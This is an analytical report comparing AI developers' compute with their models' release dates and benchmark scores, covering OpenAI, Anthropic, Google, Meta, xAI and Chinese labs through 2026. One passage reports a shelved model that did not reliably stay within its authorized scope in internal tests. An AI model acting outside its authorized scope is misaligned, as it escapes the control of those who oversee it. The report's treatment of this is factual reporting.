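For a follower with fixed compute, the wait ranges from seven months to just over two years, depending only on the efficiency rate. The range is narrower if the follower's compute grows, because that growth then closes much of the gap. The second column is therefore the safer guide for two large developers, while the first suits a company that cannot get more chips.

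A follower with a fixed dollar budget catches up slightly sooner than the first column shows, because chips also become cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Combining this with a threefold efficiency gain shortens the wait from 25 months to 19.

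A developer that matches the leader's old model may still be behind, because rising efficiency helps the leader too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. Through the access effect, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more developers can afford it. Through the performance effect, a given investment buys better performance each year. In their example, a large company reaches a capability first, a mid-sized company follows, and finally an individual can afford it. By then the large company has much better models.

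The same happens in the table's first column if the leader's compute also doesn't change. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower matches the leader's old model after 15 months. By then the leader has improved its methods too, so it still has ten times the follower's effective compute and a 15-month lead.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, then relax this assumption because large companies can hire the best researchers and increasingly keep their advances secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Such advances now spread mostly when employees change companies, details leak, or another developer finds them independently. The more slowly they spread, the more a compute gap understates the lead in capability.

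A ceiling on performance has the opposite effect. Once the leader's model gets nearly everything right, additional effective compute barely improves it, while followers keep catching up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can lead by much on that task. On a benchmark near its maximum, a lead measured by release dates may likewise be close to zero, even between developers with very different amounts of compute.

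### Release lags in the efficiency estimates

Every rate measured from real models uses release dates, so the release lag also affects these rates. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and a follower matches it the next January with a tenth of the compute. The compute needed to match the leader has fallen tenfold in a year. But if the leader waited seven months to release its model and the follower waited one, the releases are only six months apart. An analyst would calculate a tenfold fall in six months, or 100-fold a year.

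GPT-4 is the most important case, because OpenAI held it for seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* starts the trend lines for the four lowest scores it tracks at that release. The line for the second-lowest score is based on only three models. It covers 13 months and shows the compute needed to reach that score falling 70-fold a year. If the line started in August 2022 instead, it would cover 20 months, and the same total fall in compute would work out to about 16-fold a year.

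At the highest of the four scores, where eight models set the line over 28 months, the same correction lowers the rate from about nine to about six. Both corrections are approximate. They ignore the later models' lags, and the line is a best fit, so it does not run exactly from the first model to the last. OpenAI also probably continued post-training after August 2022, which would make the correction smaller. Still, the correction lowers the rate whenever the first model's lag was longer than those of the models that matched it.

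Starting from GPT-4 causes a further error at the lowest scores, because weaker models had almost certainly reached some of them before. The author gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example, but it could not be included because it has no compute estimate. Since GPT-4 used much more compute than these models, starting from it makes the later fall in the compute needed to reach those scores look steeper.

The lag affects statistical estimates less, because only a change in its length distorts them. If it shrank from seven months to one over three years, a true efficiency gain of 4.4-fold a year would look like the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues found.

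This contamination would make a compute check partly circular. In the example with the 100-fold rate, an analyst who used that rate to convert the follower's tenfold disadvantage into time would get six months, which is the gap between the two releases. The calculation would reproduce the release-based lead it was supposed to test, although the true lead was a year.

Counting from the release makes sense for one part of catching up, because a follower can train on a leader's output only once it has access to the model. If a developer keeps a model secret, followers have neither its output to train on nor proof that the capability is possible. Rates measured on released models would therefore overstate how quickly others could match a secret one, even after correcting the dates.

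### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the better model, but it very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each earlier whole-number version of GPT.

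Better post-training has loosened the link between training compute and capability. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they learned to make models reason through problems step by step, and tripling post-training compute began to help at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

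The analysts suppose that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would have given the same performance, cutting the total about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. The analysts describe the tenfold reduction in pre-training as a rough figure, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark.

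OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but analysts say it started from a smaller one because it lacked the time and compute for experiments. Post-training requires a lot of testing, which takes more compute with a larger model, and high-quality data, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore seems to have done as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The company has not confirmed this account, which rests on outside estimates of both models' compute.

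On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At a k of 0.168, this difference suggests a 28-fold increase in effective compute. The highest and lowest k from the Llama families give increases of 16-fold and 106-fold. Part of the increase did not come from training efficiency, because GPT-5 got its score while using extra compute to reason about each question.

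GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Judging OpenAI by its latest model's training compute would therefore have suggested that it fell back between February and August 2025, while judging it by its largest run so far would have suggested no change. The total compute OpenAI used for research and development was a better indicator. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on this compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

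In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Fivefold yearly growth, the rate for the largest training runs, would have multiplied compute by more than 50 over the same period. For much of that time, the best models did not come from the largest runs. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

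The analysts expected this phase to be short. Post-training compute was growing by as much as tenfold every four months, so it would soon be a large part of the total, and tripling it would then be almost as expensive as tripling the whole run. They predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest supports that prediction. If post-training now takes a large share of the compute at every leading developer, compute may again be a better guide to capability than it was in 2025. A new technique could loosen the link again, and outsiders might learn of it only when a model came out.

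### When one model trains another

Distillation makes training compute harder to define as well as to measure. Epoch AI asks whether, when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger one. Analysts normally count only the smaller model's own training run, which can make that model look extremely efficient.

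An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train. The usual count includes only a model's own training compute, so it makes DistilBERT more than 30 times as efficient as BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been trained this way without BERT.

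Epoch AI notes that effective compute only partly applies to distillation. A better algorithm lets a developer reach an old level of capability with less compute and also reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Distillation offers only the first benefit. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distilling the best one produces a copy that takes less compute to train, but it doesn't help a developer with 10^25 FLOP surpass that model.

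Whether to count the compute used to train a private teacher model can matter more than the other errors, since a teacher that took ten times the compute of its public student represents about 17 months of growth. The right count depends on the purpose. A developer that was the first to reach a capability had to train the teacher, so leaving it out makes the developer's methods look better than they were. A follower that learns from a rival's model did not have to train the teacher, so the smaller count is the one to use when estimating how soon it can catch up.

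Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was distilled or how much synthetic data went into its training, because companies rarely disclose either. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but they acknowledge that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, some of the compute used for GPT-4.5 contributed to o3 but isn't included in o3's own training compute.

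## Compute against release dates: the leading US developers

At the end of 2025, the five largest US developers ranked in almost the same order by the chips they could use as by the scores of their released models, except for Meta. The order by known training runs was quite different, with xAI first.

The table shows the three measures side by side. The compute gaps, calculated earlier from total H100e, assume fourfold growth a year. The scores come from the ECI as Epoch AI published it on September 1, 2026. The last column gives the number of months from the day OpenAI first released a model that beat the developer's best score to December 31, 2025.

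| Developer | Months behind OpenAI in compute | Largest run with a usable estimate (FLOP) | Best released model (ECI) | Months behind OpenAI by release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | GPT-4.5, probably above 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | none | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.3 × 10^25 | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | 5 |
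| Meta | 5 | Llama 4 Behemoth, above 6 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Maverick (133.0) | 16 |
| xAI | 9 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (146.9) | 9 |

The two columns differ by at most two months for every developer except Meta, but some of that agreement is luck. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.03 points below GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored 0.15 below OpenAI's o3. If differences of less than a point count as ties, Anthropic's gap by release dates shrinks from five months to less than one, and xAI's from nine to five. Scores also change by more than a point when Epoch AI adds new results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of 156.6 in the data for the open-model comparison and 154.6 in September.

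The ECI ranking also depends on when it is made. OpenAI released ten of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and August 2026, Google released two and Anthropic released one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record for 23 days in late 2025, so a ranking on December 1 would have put Google first.

The training-run column is the least informative because it has no usable estimates for Google or for Anthropic's later models, which were probably larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It shows little except that xAI, with the fewest chips, appears to have carried out the largest run.

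A developer's releases can fail to match its compute because of a long release lag, poor efficiency or the way it divides its chips, and each cause has different signs. When a long lag ends, many months of progress become public at once. Poor efficiency produces large training runs with mediocre scores, and adding chips doesn't fix it. A company that uses most of its chips for other work will have a large stock of chips but small training runs.

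### Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, it scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro on the ECI, well within the margin of error, and it never held the record. GPT-5 overtook it a month later, despite using far less training compute.

xAI, the smallest of the five developers, could have the largest run because it devoted a much larger share of its computing capacity to that run. It had about 134,000 H100e at the end of 2024. At 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have kept all of them busy for three and a half months. GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have kept the chips OpenAI had at that date busy for five days. xAI added chips during 2025, so its run took a smaller share of its capacity than this comparison suggests, but still a far larger share than GPT-5 took of OpenAI's.

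OpenAI had good reasons not to do the same. According to Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. That would have been "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI also lacked a single site large enough for the run, and spreading a run over several sites wastes some of the compute.

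Neither the allocation of chips nor a release lag explains why such a large run scored no better. xAI could not have started a run of this size before Colossus 1 was fully operational in September 2024, ten months before the release. If Grok 4 was built with methods that were ten months out of date, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lag would account for a factor of about 4.4, while the estimated efficiency gap to GPT-5 was a factor of 12 to 18.

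The remaining explanations are weaker algorithms or a bad compute estimate. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology favors the first. "They kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", he told Transformer. Other outsiders share the suspicion, but it rests on the same speculative figures. xAI could resolve the question by publishing how many chips it used and how long the run lasted.

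Later Grok models provide indirect evidence on whether xAI's problem was efficiency. If it was, xAI should have stayed behind even with larger data centers. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, scored 156.2, a level OpenAI had passed in February. xAI was still about seven months behind, which is consistent with an efficiency problem, although by then its parent company was also renting out some of the chips.

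### Meta

At the end of 2025, Meta was five months behind OpenAI in compute but 16 months behind in releases. Even at the low end of the estimate for its AI lab, 606,000 H100e, the compute gap was only nine months. Compute alone would explain the 16-month lag only if the lab had about 290,000 H100e.

Meta seems to have used its training compute inefficiently. Behemoth used at least about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, yet it did not clearly beat its rivals, so the size of Meta's training runs wasn't the problem either. Meta disclosed the run, so this case does not depend on a secret model.

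Later results support that reading. On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6. Meta's best score had risen by almost 20 points in a year, compared with a trend of 14 for the frontier. OpenAI had first passed Muse Spark's score in December, so Meta was now only four months behind. By Epoch AI's earlier scores, which had Muse Spark at 155.1, the gap was two months. Meta had already had the chips but lacked a way to use them well, so compute had been the better guide to where it would be a few months later.

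A jump of 20 points could also reflect a long delay between training and release. Knowing when Meta trained Muse Spark would show whether it does. If Meta finished the model in 2025, its position at the end of that year was not as poor as it appeared.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's compute was about equal to OpenAI's, yet Google looked much weaker for most of 2026. The next table gives each developer's best score as of September 1, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out.

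| Developer | Best model | Release date (2026) | ECI | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | ahead |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 | 7 |

Google's gap had grown from less than a month to six months. But every Gemini model that Epoch AI scored between March and August belonged to the Flash line, Google's smaller and cheaper models. The last larger one was Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, so the ECI was comparing Google's small models with its rivals' largest.

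Google returned to the top in the fall with Gemini 4. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. As with Meta, Google's chip count had been a better guide to what it could do than its summer releases. It is unknown whether Google was holding back a large model during the summer or did not yet have a good one, and only training dates would show which.

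Anthropic has sometimes led despite having less compute than OpenAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 21% more compute for research and development, which Anthropic could offset by being about a fifth more efficient. That advantage is small next to the 12-fold gap that may separate OpenAI from xAI.

Release lag also played a part at least once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the ECI record on June 20, 2024 and held it until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12. Anthropic led all summer by release dates, but OpenAI had more compute, with 386,000 H100e to Anthropic's 209,000 at the end of that year. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI had been working on o1 in secret since November 2023. It may not have had a version better than Sonnet by June, but it probably had one well before September, so compute gave the more accurate order for at least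 part of the summer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March, and Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April. Claude Fable 5, which Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026) calls Anthropic's first publicly available model of the Mythos class, came out on June 9, 105 days after staff received the early version.

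Judged by release dates, Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI throughout April and May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23 with a score of 161.7, when Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.9. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28 with a score of 157.7, and 12 days later it released Fable 5, which scored 162.5. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 was four months of progress. A long release lag produces this kind of jump, but lag doesn't explain all of it, because Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview.

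The ECI has no score for Mythos Preview, although Epoch AI tested the model before release. Anthropic built its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, but too few tests link the two versions for anyone to compare their scores.

If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had a model of GPT-5.5 Pro's level 58 days before OpenAI released one. But outside testers were using GPT-5.5 before its release, by April 2, so the dated evidence for the two models is only 37 days apart. Judged by compute, Anthropic was also behind, but by less than two months in R&D, somewhat closer to this rough parity than the three-month gap in release dates. The chips at Project Rainier showed only that Anthropic could have trained such a model, and people learned from the system card that it had.

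### GPT-6 Astra

Fable 5 kept the record for 86 days, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Anthropic led by release dates during that time, though by less than a point. OpenAI had told the US government by August 7 that it would delay Astra, so at least 27 of those days were release lag.

Judged by compute, OpenAI appeared to lead all summer. It had the largest stock of chips at the end of 2025 and planned to spend far more than Anthropic in 2026. Two buildings at Abilene had been running for almost a year, and no public model was known to have come from them. Latent Space later called Astra the first Stargate model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to major investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

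Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's updated Claude Fable 5.1. Compute had therefore been a better guide than release dates to who had the stronger model in August. But it had not indicated when that model would be released, and the evidence of a delay came from Axios.

Astra also did not lead in every domain. On mathematics benchmarks alone it scored a record 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. At 14 points a year, OpenAI was almost two months ahead overall and two and a half months behind on software. A single count of chips or FLOP cannot show that difference.

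### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. A model can fail such a test and still be very capable, so the shelved model counts toward a lead as defined here.

The model does not appear in the public record. OpenAI's next Astra was GPT-6.2, released on November 17, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company compared it with GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. OpenAI had a newer model for at least the last 50 of the 75 days when, by release dates, its best model did not improve.

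Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was as good as Fable 5.2, OpenAI was at least six weeks ahead, even though the release dates put it eight days behind. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, the release dates were about right. Compute can't show which is true, because a company can produce an update like this with little additional training compute and without adding chips. A benchmark score for GPT-6.1 Astra would show it, but none is public.

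### The ECI's new method and the order in November

On November 4, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. Epoch AI's new model still assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Near that midpoint, a two-point lead on the ECI adds about ten percentage points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (α = 0.21), but only four on WeirdML (α = 0.08).

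Epoch AI has changed its statistical method from resampling the benchmark results to using a Bayesian model. The new method produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the results, each covering all the AI models and benchmarks. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this allows direct comparisons between AI models. An analyst can count the share of sets in which one AI model beats another, instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

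The model uses only benchmark results, with no assumptions about compute or release date, so the ECI is evidence independent of chip counts.

Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9% because its statistical method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Under the formula, using ARC-AGI alone, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. Results on other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the best models have the most near-perfect scores, so the choice could still affect which model leads.

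Neither of the two models at the top of the ECI in mid-November met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Which of the two is better depends on the test:

- On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum reasoning setting. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62, according to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.
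- On GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it poor at software engineering.
- OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. The comparison left out nine of the 122 tasks for Fable 5.2.

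Google followed closely. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Gemini 4 Carbon to November 10 and Gemini 4 Neon to November 18, so all three companies released flagship models within ten days. They could easily have finished those models in a different order, because release lags vary. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, so Anthropic could have finished it up to five months before releasing it. Google gave Carbon to cybersecurity defenders first, while Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, on the same day.

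OpenAI still led in compute. Anthropic was on course to spend about 58% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2026, a gap of six months if OpenAI's spending triples each year. If Anthropic still paid a third less than OpenAI for each unit of compute, the gap would shrink to about a month and a half. If both companies' spending kept growing at its recent pace, Anthropic's would overtake OpenAI's in 2028.

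## Compute against release dates: the United States and China

At the end of 2025, OpenAI led each of its main US rivals in compute by less than a year. Chinese developers were about two years behind in training compute, by one widely cited estimate, yet they release models that match US models from only months earlier.

### Growth in training compute since 2021

Epoch AI compared the training compute of Chinese language models with that of models from the rest of the world, using its database as of January 7, 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of the developers was headquartered in China. It included only models that were among the ten largest in their group by training compute when released, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since October 2021, the compute of the Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold for the others. At 2.9-fold a year,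 Chinese developers would need two years to reach the level the others had reached by January 2025.

The two years are a wait, which is longer than the lead. Two years of growth at 2.9-fold make a gap of about 8.4-fold. The other developers were growing faster, so they had been at the Chinese level

ln 8.4 ÷ ln 4.8 = 1.36 years

earlier, or about 16 months. A lag in released models also counts back to the date when the leader was at the follower's level, so 16 months is the right figure to compare with it.

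The result depends somewhat on the statistical fit. A simpler rule for choosing the trend lines would have given growth of 3.5-fold in China and 4.3-fold elsewhere. Chinese developers would then need a year and a half, but the lead would still be 15 to 16 months.

The database also lacked compute figures for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the analysts estimated them from benchmark scores. These estimates could exaggerate the gap if the developers were unusually efficient, but Epoch AI reports that adding the 11 models did not noticeably change the result.

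Epoch AI's page still used the January 2025 data in late November 2026, and there does not seem to be a newer version. If both trends continued, the gap would have grown to about 18-fold by July 2026. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose pre-training took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Training Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, took about 21 times as much.

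Other comparisons give very different ratios. If GPT-6 Astra's training run lasted 60 to 120 days, it used 16 to 54 times as much compute as Kimi K3's, while GPT-5's used less than three times as much. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained Kimi K3 on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the amount the delivery company Meituan reported for LongCat 2.0. If Moonshot used twice as much text, the compute estimate for Kimi K3 would double and these ratios would halve.

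Training compute estimates are often better for Chinese models than for US ones, because many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. Epoch AI rates its figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as "Confident", but not its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Much of the uncertainty about the compute gap therefore comes from the estimates for US models.

### Lags in released models

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

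Estimated lags are shorter for open-weight models. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. But open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, because OpenAI and Google also publish some and Alibaba sells its Qwen3-Max only as a service.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On CAISI's combined scale, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

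In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall level close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity level close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos.

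| Test | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Chinese, average since 2023 | 7 |
| ECI | Open-weight, October 2025 | 3 |
| ECI | Open-weight, early 2026 | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks, those with public data | Open-weight | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks, those with private data | Open-weight | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | Open-weight | 4 to 7 |
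| Furniture assembly | Open-weight | 7 |

Most of these lags are at most about half the 16-month lead in compute. This may be because Chinese developers get more from each FLOP than US developers did when they reached the same level, because they release their models sooner, or because the benchmarks make their models look better than they are.

### Greater efficiency

A follower trains later than the leader did, so it can use better methods. The formula for a lead in effective compute shows how much better they have to be. If R is the compute ratio, g the yearly growth of the leader's compute and T the lag in years, the yearly efficiency gain a that reconciles them is

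a = R^(1/T) ÷ g

The table uses a growth rate of 4.8 and two compute gaps: the 8.4-fold gap of January 2025 and the roughly 20-fold gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K3.

| Lag in released models | Efficiency gain needed, 8.4-fold gap | Efficiency gain needed, 20-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 120× a year | 1,700× a year |
| 6 months | 15× a year | 83× a year |
| 8 months | 5× a year | 19× a year |
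| 10 months | 3× a year | 8× a year |

Most estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from about 3-fold to 10-fold, while the catch-up rates run from 16-fold to 60-fold. Efficiency gains at these rates can therefore account for a lag of six to ten months given the compute gap of early 2025. Given the larger gap of 2026, they can account for a lag of eight months only at a rate within the catch-up range, and they cannot account for a lag of four months. The catch-up rates probably come in part from Chinese models that matched US ones, so their agreement with the lags is weaker evidence than it looks.

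Comparing two models gives a similar result. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the ECI in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier, with about 11 times the estimated training compute. Catch-up rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year would cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of four to seven in that time. The remaining difference is well within the error of the GPT-5 compute estimate.

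Some of the efficiency comes from model design. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Its estimated pre-training compute is about the same as GPT-4's, yet it was one of the strongest models in the world when it came out 40 months later. US developers can use such designs too, so the designs help a follower match an old model but not overtake the leader's next one.

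Another part may come from distillation. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from US models (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026). Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

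The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation. One possible reason is that US companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a company copying their models would learn little about it. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the US models on cybersecurity than overall, the opposite of what this theory predicts for Chinese models in general.

### Shorter release lags

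Chinese developers may release models sooner after training than US developers do. Amodei's dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 suggest that Anthropic took one to four months longer than DeepSeek to release its model after training.

A longer US release lag cannot explain why the US lead over China is longer in compute than in capability. Epoch AI's compute study also uses publication dates, so the lag shortens both measured leads by the same amount. If US companies hold their models 3 months longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is 10 months instead of 7 in capability and 19 instead of 16 in compute, which is still a difference of 9 months.

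Withholding models from general release matters most in cybersecurity, where US companies have done it most. CAISI's tests included the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%. GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in that comparison, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Measuring the gap from GPT-5.5 would therefore understate the US lead.

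### Benchmarks that flatter followers

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI measured an eight-month lag on its own tests, which it chose before seeing the results.

The difference is clearest in software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the public test and slightly worse on the private one. The developers may have trained on problems similar to the public ones, or the public test may be too easy to separate the best models.

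Mathematics benchmarks have the second problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. These scores are so close to the maximum that a lead would hardly show.

CAISI has a stake in US technology, and the details of a test can disadvantage foreign models. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for errors. For GLM-5.2 it also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics; scores on those tests were 5 to 10% lower without it. Skipping such steps would overstate the lag.

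Impressions of who leads in AI can change quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which warns against taking Moonshot's own scores at face value.

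A week later, the two government institutes published much less favorable results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading US models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and their overall cybersecurity score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone.

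The gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the date of measurement, and it is close to its smallest just after a Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several US companies had released new models.

Percentages can also mislead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% on the LiveBench test in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Converting that 2.3-point difference into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores are rising.

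Correcting for benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' capabilities increases their estimated lag behind American models from a few weeks or months to between six and ten months. Efficiency must explain the rest of the gap between their capability and their compute.

### Horinger and Huawei's output

Chinese data centers are further behind their American counterparts than Chinese models are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and counts a building as operating when its cooling fans appear to be turning.

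| Date | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
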